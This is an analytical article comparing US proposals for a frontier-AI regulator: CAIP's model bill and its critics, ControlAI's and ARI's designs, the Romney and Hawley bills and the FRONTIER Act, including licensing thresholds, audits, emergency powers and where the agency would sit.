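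Under the Congressional Review Act, a major federal rule normally waits 60 days before taking effect, which gives Congress time to disapprove it. If Congress does, the agency cannot issue another rule that is "substantially the same". CAIP's bill would let the agency's head skip the wait by finding that delay would leave a major security risk in place. The bill would also treat a rule as new if one material threshold or consequence differed by at least 20% from the rejected version. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the agency could issue a stricter one at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put it into force immediately.

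Mowshowitz defended the power to skip the wait, because Congress could still disapprove the rule afterwards. He agreed that Chilson had "a strong point" about the 20% clause and said CAIP should remove it. This seems right, because a fixed percentage does not show that anything important has changed, although an agency may well need to return with a revised rule when the technology changes.

Under the same section, if the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a judge could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that overturning it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Another clause states that Congress intends to delegate broadly. It is meant to address the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims very large powers. Mowshowitz was uneasy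 about this language but doubted that Congress could keep up with AI if it had to settle the details itself.

A reader commenting on a repost of his review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, was more critical, calling the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but would have to make formal findings to loosen them. The commenter also counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal legislation and saw each as a possible point of failure. The count is one person's estimate, but the judicial review clause does create a ratchet, because it protects only changes that make rules stricter.

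Will Duffield of the Cato Institute objected to the whole permit system as an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means that the government forbids speech in advance, and American courts are especially hostile to it. The objection applies most directly to the permits for weights and deployment, if weights are a form of speech, which is unsettled. Mowshowitz replied mainly that Cato's analysts say this kind of thing about every bill, which does not answer the legal point. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks to AI regulation, gives a better answer. It lists First Amendment challenges as one of three classes of legal challenge that could invalidate limits on AI development or release, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it carefully.

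Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to the severability clause. Most large statutes have one, so that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. In its version, CAIP warns that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm", and asks courts to amend an unconstitutional provision if striking it would leave the Act ineffective. Mittelsteadt paraphrased this as saying that AI is too scary to follow the constitution. That is unfair, because the clause asks judges to reduce risk only "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution". Mowshowitz liked the clause because he thought courts should try to preserve what Congress intended, but he admitted that it might well achieve nothing, since by default American law does not let judges rewrite statutes.

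Mowshowitz worried most about the agency's discretion. Because the agency would score reputation and "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", a company could follow every rule and still not get a permit. An administration could use this to shut out newcomers or a particular person, such as Elon Musk. Mowshowitz wanted more of the criteria to be fixed requirements. But he also thought that a determined company could game any purely technical list, and that rules strict enough to withstand gaming would have to be much harsher on everyone, a problem he did not claim to have solved.

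Mowshowitz found the bill evasive about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It directed officials to weigh the benefits of open development fairly and to make no automatic determinations. Yet by his count such a model would fail five of the eight original deployment criteria, because its developer cannot trace its use, monitor it, switch it off or prevent later modifications, and users can train away its alignment. He accepted that result and thought the law should simply forbid open weights for high-concern models. Supporters of open models would oppose such a ban, but they have as much reason as he does to want the bill to be explicit about it.

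Mowshowitz also showed the text to an unnamed adviser with experience of getting political work done outside AI. The adviser called it "a very good v1" but objected most strongly to creating a new agency, because an existing one would already have administrators and enforcement staff and could start sooner. Mowshowitz thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture, but he left the question open.

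Other readers thought the bill was too weak. Jules Robins, who read it at Mowshowitz's request, noted that a developer might train a frontier model on scattered ordinary computers, where hardware monitoring would miss it. A commenter on the repost asked what use an American agency would be if other countries kept building. Green-Lowe answered a similar objection in 2025 by arguing that international agreements would be easier to negotiate once the United States had acted. He expected the security rules to slow the flow of technology to China more than audits would slow American companies, and estimated that full testing would add about three weeks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 60-day panels proposed in 2024, though it may be reasonable for the audits that replaced them.

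### 406 meetings and a closure

By May 2025 CAIP, which never had more than ten full-time employees, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted its edits to their draft AI bills, for example to strengthen a safety office's powers or keep its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed, and he did not expect Congress to enact CAIP's own bill soon either. He wanted to have a detailed plan ready, and to have earned the trust of people in Congress, by the time a disaster or a near miss changed the politics. He thought advocates had wasted a political opening in spring 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer.

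CAIP needed about $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left when Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations. It ran out of money and closed later in 2025. In 2024 donors had given six-figure sums after half-hour calls, but funding fell by more than half the next year. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among those that gave nothing. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism. They said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, or that they had heard bad things from third parties.

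People familiar with the funders put more of the blame on CAIP. They thought it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Its staff had also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Others blamed the donors, who tend to have research backgrounds and hold lobbying to a higher standard, partly because clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan.

Two comments under Green-Lowe's appeal offered further theories. One was that hostile press coverage had made donors nervous about supporting federal policy work. The other was that many large funders have ties to AI companies and would rather not slow them down, though the commenter was unsure and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, had funded CAIP.

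A general preference for research cannot explain the collapse by itself, because donors presumably had the same preference in 2024, when they were giving freely. Plausible explanations for the change within about a year include CAIP's reputation, the press coverage and the political outlook after the 2024 election. The funders' reported reasons fit the explanations based on reputation and political outlook, and none was an objection to the model bills.

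## Do other advocates want a new agency, or new powers for an old one?

Gladstone AI, like CAIP, wants a new agency. Its 2024 action plan calls on Congress to create one with power to write rules and issue licences. Other advocates have firm views on what the regulator should do but are flexible about where in government to put it. Members of Congress have mostly favoured existing departments.

### ControlAI's commission

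ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning CAISI into the regulator and renaming it the US AI Security Institute. Congress would write the institute into law, take it out of the Commerce Department and let it regulate frontier models. A bipartisan commission would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president would nominate members for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from regulated companies could cover the costs.

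This structure protects the regulator only if the president cannot dismiss commissioners at will. ControlAI explains how commissioners would be appointed but not how they could be removed. President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, even though its statute allows removal only for causes such as neglect of duty.

Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the capacity of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. A hundred H100s running at full capacity would take about three years to reach the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover many sites that could not realistically train a frontier model.

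Under ControlAI's proposal, companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence stating the product's purpose and sector. ControlAI wants this to stop developers from avoiding other sectors' rules by getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved for one narrow use. But it would greatly enlarge the agency's job. Advocates usually tell small companies that a frontier regulator would deal with only a few developers, whereas this one would deal with anyone who builds a chatbot on a leading model. The agency would automatically approve products that closely resemble licensed ones, which would reduce the work, but officials would still have to judge the resemblance.

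The regulator would also enforce some outright bans that apply even to models below the thresholds. For example, developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks or use AI systems to develop other AI systems.

ControlAI is much less strict about where to put the institute. In a footnote, it accepts that Congress might leave it in the Commerce Department, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign investment. It advises against only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

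### ARI's path to a stronger regulator

ARI based its proposals on existing institutions. At its launch in March 2024, it proposed an AI Auditing Oversight Board and more money for NIST. Under that plan, NIST would probably have become the leading federal AI regulator, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*. ARI modeled the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created to supervise the auditors of listed companies. In *Our Priorities*, its standing list of recommendations, ARI asks Congress to strengthen CAISI and establish it in law. In March 2026 its president, Brad Carson, suggested in testimony to a Senate committee that Congress could have agencies set liability standards for different categories of risk.

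Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, describes a much stronger regulator but leaves open where in government it would sit. Under the blueprint, Congress could give all the functions to one authority, such as the Commerce Department, or divide them among several.

The blueprint covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects this to cover a handful of companies. The rules would apply to models a company uses only internally, so the government would not have to wait for a release.

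Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of human control

The regulator could add risks to this list but not remove any. It would also set and periodically revise binding minimum standards for the frameworks. The technical rules could loosen as safety science improved, but the public's safety margin could never shrink. This limit will be hard to apply because the regulator would need a way to compare the protection from two different sets of safeguards.

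Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published blueprints for federal legislation too. ARI agrees that the developers have the deepest technical expertise and wants them to contribute to the standards. But it insists that the government write the standards, because a company that sets its own safety commitments can revise them at will.

### Who checks the developers

ARI distinguishes compliance checks, which test whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy checks, which test whether that framework meets the federal standards. A company could pass a compliance check by following a weak framework. ARI would let private firms help with compliance checks but leave adequacy checks to the government, because adequacy judgements shape the next round of standards.

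The examinations are modeled on those of the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing supervisory teams on the largest banks. A similar team would inspect each developer's safety practices while technical staff tested its models. Tests can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, and a company that never ran the tests can be found through inspections.

Private verification would grow in three phases:

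1. The government conducts every examination.
2. For each risk, the government and one accredited private firm both examine the developer, which chooses the firm.
3. Two private firms examine the developer for each risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Each risk would move through these phases separately, once officials certified that enough qualified firms existed. The government would conduct some examinations itself throughout, so that its staff could still check the private work. ARI is unsure whether a healthy market of verifiers will emerge and designed the plan to work without one. The first phase would therefore need a large, skilled federal staff, and ARI does not estimate the cost.

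The audit board of 2024 is used again here as a model for supervising the private firms. The regulator would inspect the firms' work, pay them from a fund of fees collected from developers, and cap the share of revenue a firm could earn from any one developer. Passing an examination would never shield a developer from lawsuits. This is stricter than Carson's March testimony, which suggested that Congress could offer safe harbours to companies that accepted outside review.

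For automated AI research, ARI adapts the SEC's rules for listed companies, which must report every quarter and after major events. Developers would tell the government each quarter how much of their computing power went to autonomous research and how much of the resulting work humans had reviewed, and they would report material changes within four business days. Most of this information would stay confidential. ARI singles out automated research because it could move fast enough to make all the other standards obsolete between reviews. ControlAI would ban much of this research.

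In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The blueprint also limits preemption. Complying with the federal rules would satisfy a state law only if those rules covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could also require more. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

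### Two Senate bills

In December 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and notify the office before release. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not done enough about biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

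A developer that lost could request a second review and then appeal to the commerce secretary. Each stage was allowed 90 days, so a contested decision could take about nine months. The bill did not restrict internal use, and it barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, including loss of control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chose the Energy Department instead. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a programme there to test advanced systems, partly in classified settings. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part could still release a system that did badly in the tests.

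Hawley seems to have intended the programme as a first step. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that addresses any need for a new agency or a new office in an existing one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. It would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

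The bill would require all frontier developers to publish reports on new models and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to choose a licensed verifier to judge, every six months, whether their safety practices were adequate. The bill thus gives verifiers a judgement that ARI wants the government to make, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

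ARI welcomed parts of the bill but objected to its preemption of state laws. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the market of private verifiers would take years to develop. He also feared that the bill's loose wording could override state laws that protect patients and consumers.

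He was also uneasy about letting the developer make the initial decision to release a dangerous model. The bill treats a risk as acceptably mitigated if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and a company that profits from a release has a strong incentive to find that they do. ARI also noted that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, members of the public could report incidents to the Under Secretary, though an employee who did so would have no protection against dismissal.

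*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions section. The bill authorises no money, gives the office no special hiring powers and lets it charge very few fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers. Unlike the other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

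The sponsors' June draft would have made CAISI's director responsible for licensing the verifiers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It would also have given the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends the newer design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He argues that licensed verifiers can update their methods as AI changes, whereas technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date. Verifiers would compete for business on their reputations, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of one that did shoddy work. King thinks CAISI should supply testing methods and leave regulation to other officials. He also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI through separate legislation.

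The threat of losing its licence matters more than a verifier's reputation, because a developer may prefer a verifier known to be easy to satisfy. That threat is credible only if the Under Secretary has enough skilled staff to recognise shoddy work, and King does not say how the office would pay for them. His other suggested amendments would let the Under Secretary lower the FLOP threshold as well as raise it, and would class a developer as "very large" on heavy spending alone, so that a company with no revenue yet could not escape the strictest tier.

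In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill to give CAISI a basis in law but postponed a decision on funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that month that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but Republicans keep control until early January. Any bill not enacted by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce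 it in the new Congress.

### Choosing a home

| Proposal | Home | Head | Money and staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Independent | Bipartisan commission, confirmed by the Senate | Fees from regulated companies |
| Romney bill | Commerce Department | Under Secretary, confirmed by the Senate | $50 million; up to 50 staff outside normal hiring rules; at least eight people on loan from other agencies |
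| Hawley bill | Energy Department | Energy secretary | No sum stated |
| June 2026 House draft | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Director chosen by the commerce secretary | $100 million a year for three years; higher pay for experts |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Under Secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | No budget or special hiring powers |

Independence is the best reason to put the regulator outside the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would both choose the regulator and hold the emergency power. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of approving Fable 5 after his department had forced it offline. A commission would make it harder for one official to favour or punish a company. ARI's 72-hour rule offers some protection wherever the regulator is housed, because a judge would soon see the government's evidence. But it would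 not help a company that gives in to an informal request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because there would be no order to challenge.

A regulator's hiring and funding depend less on where it sits in government than on what Congress writes into the law. The Romney bill gave an office inside a department freedom in setting pay, and ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. An independent agency without such powers would have the same trouble recruiting as the FRONTIER Act's office. Fees would make a regulator less dependent on annual budget negotiations, but if only a few companies paid them, each would have some leverage over the regulator's budget.

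An existing department could start sooner than a new commission. CAISI already tests models and has agreements with the main developers, and the Energy Department runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets. A commission would have to wait for the president to nominate several people and the Senate to confirm them, even if it inherited CAISI's staff. But the Commerce Department would lose much of this advantage under the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a new office alongside CAISI, so the department would have to recruit a second team while the 180-day deadline was running. CAISI may also have less to offer than its record suggests, since the LessWrong post describes it as under-resourced and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

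Congress could first give the work to an existing department and decide later whether to create a separate agency. The Hawley bill would require a recommendation on that question within a year. The House Science Committee's bill would only permit the commerce secretary to study whether CAISI should become an agency within the Commerce Department.
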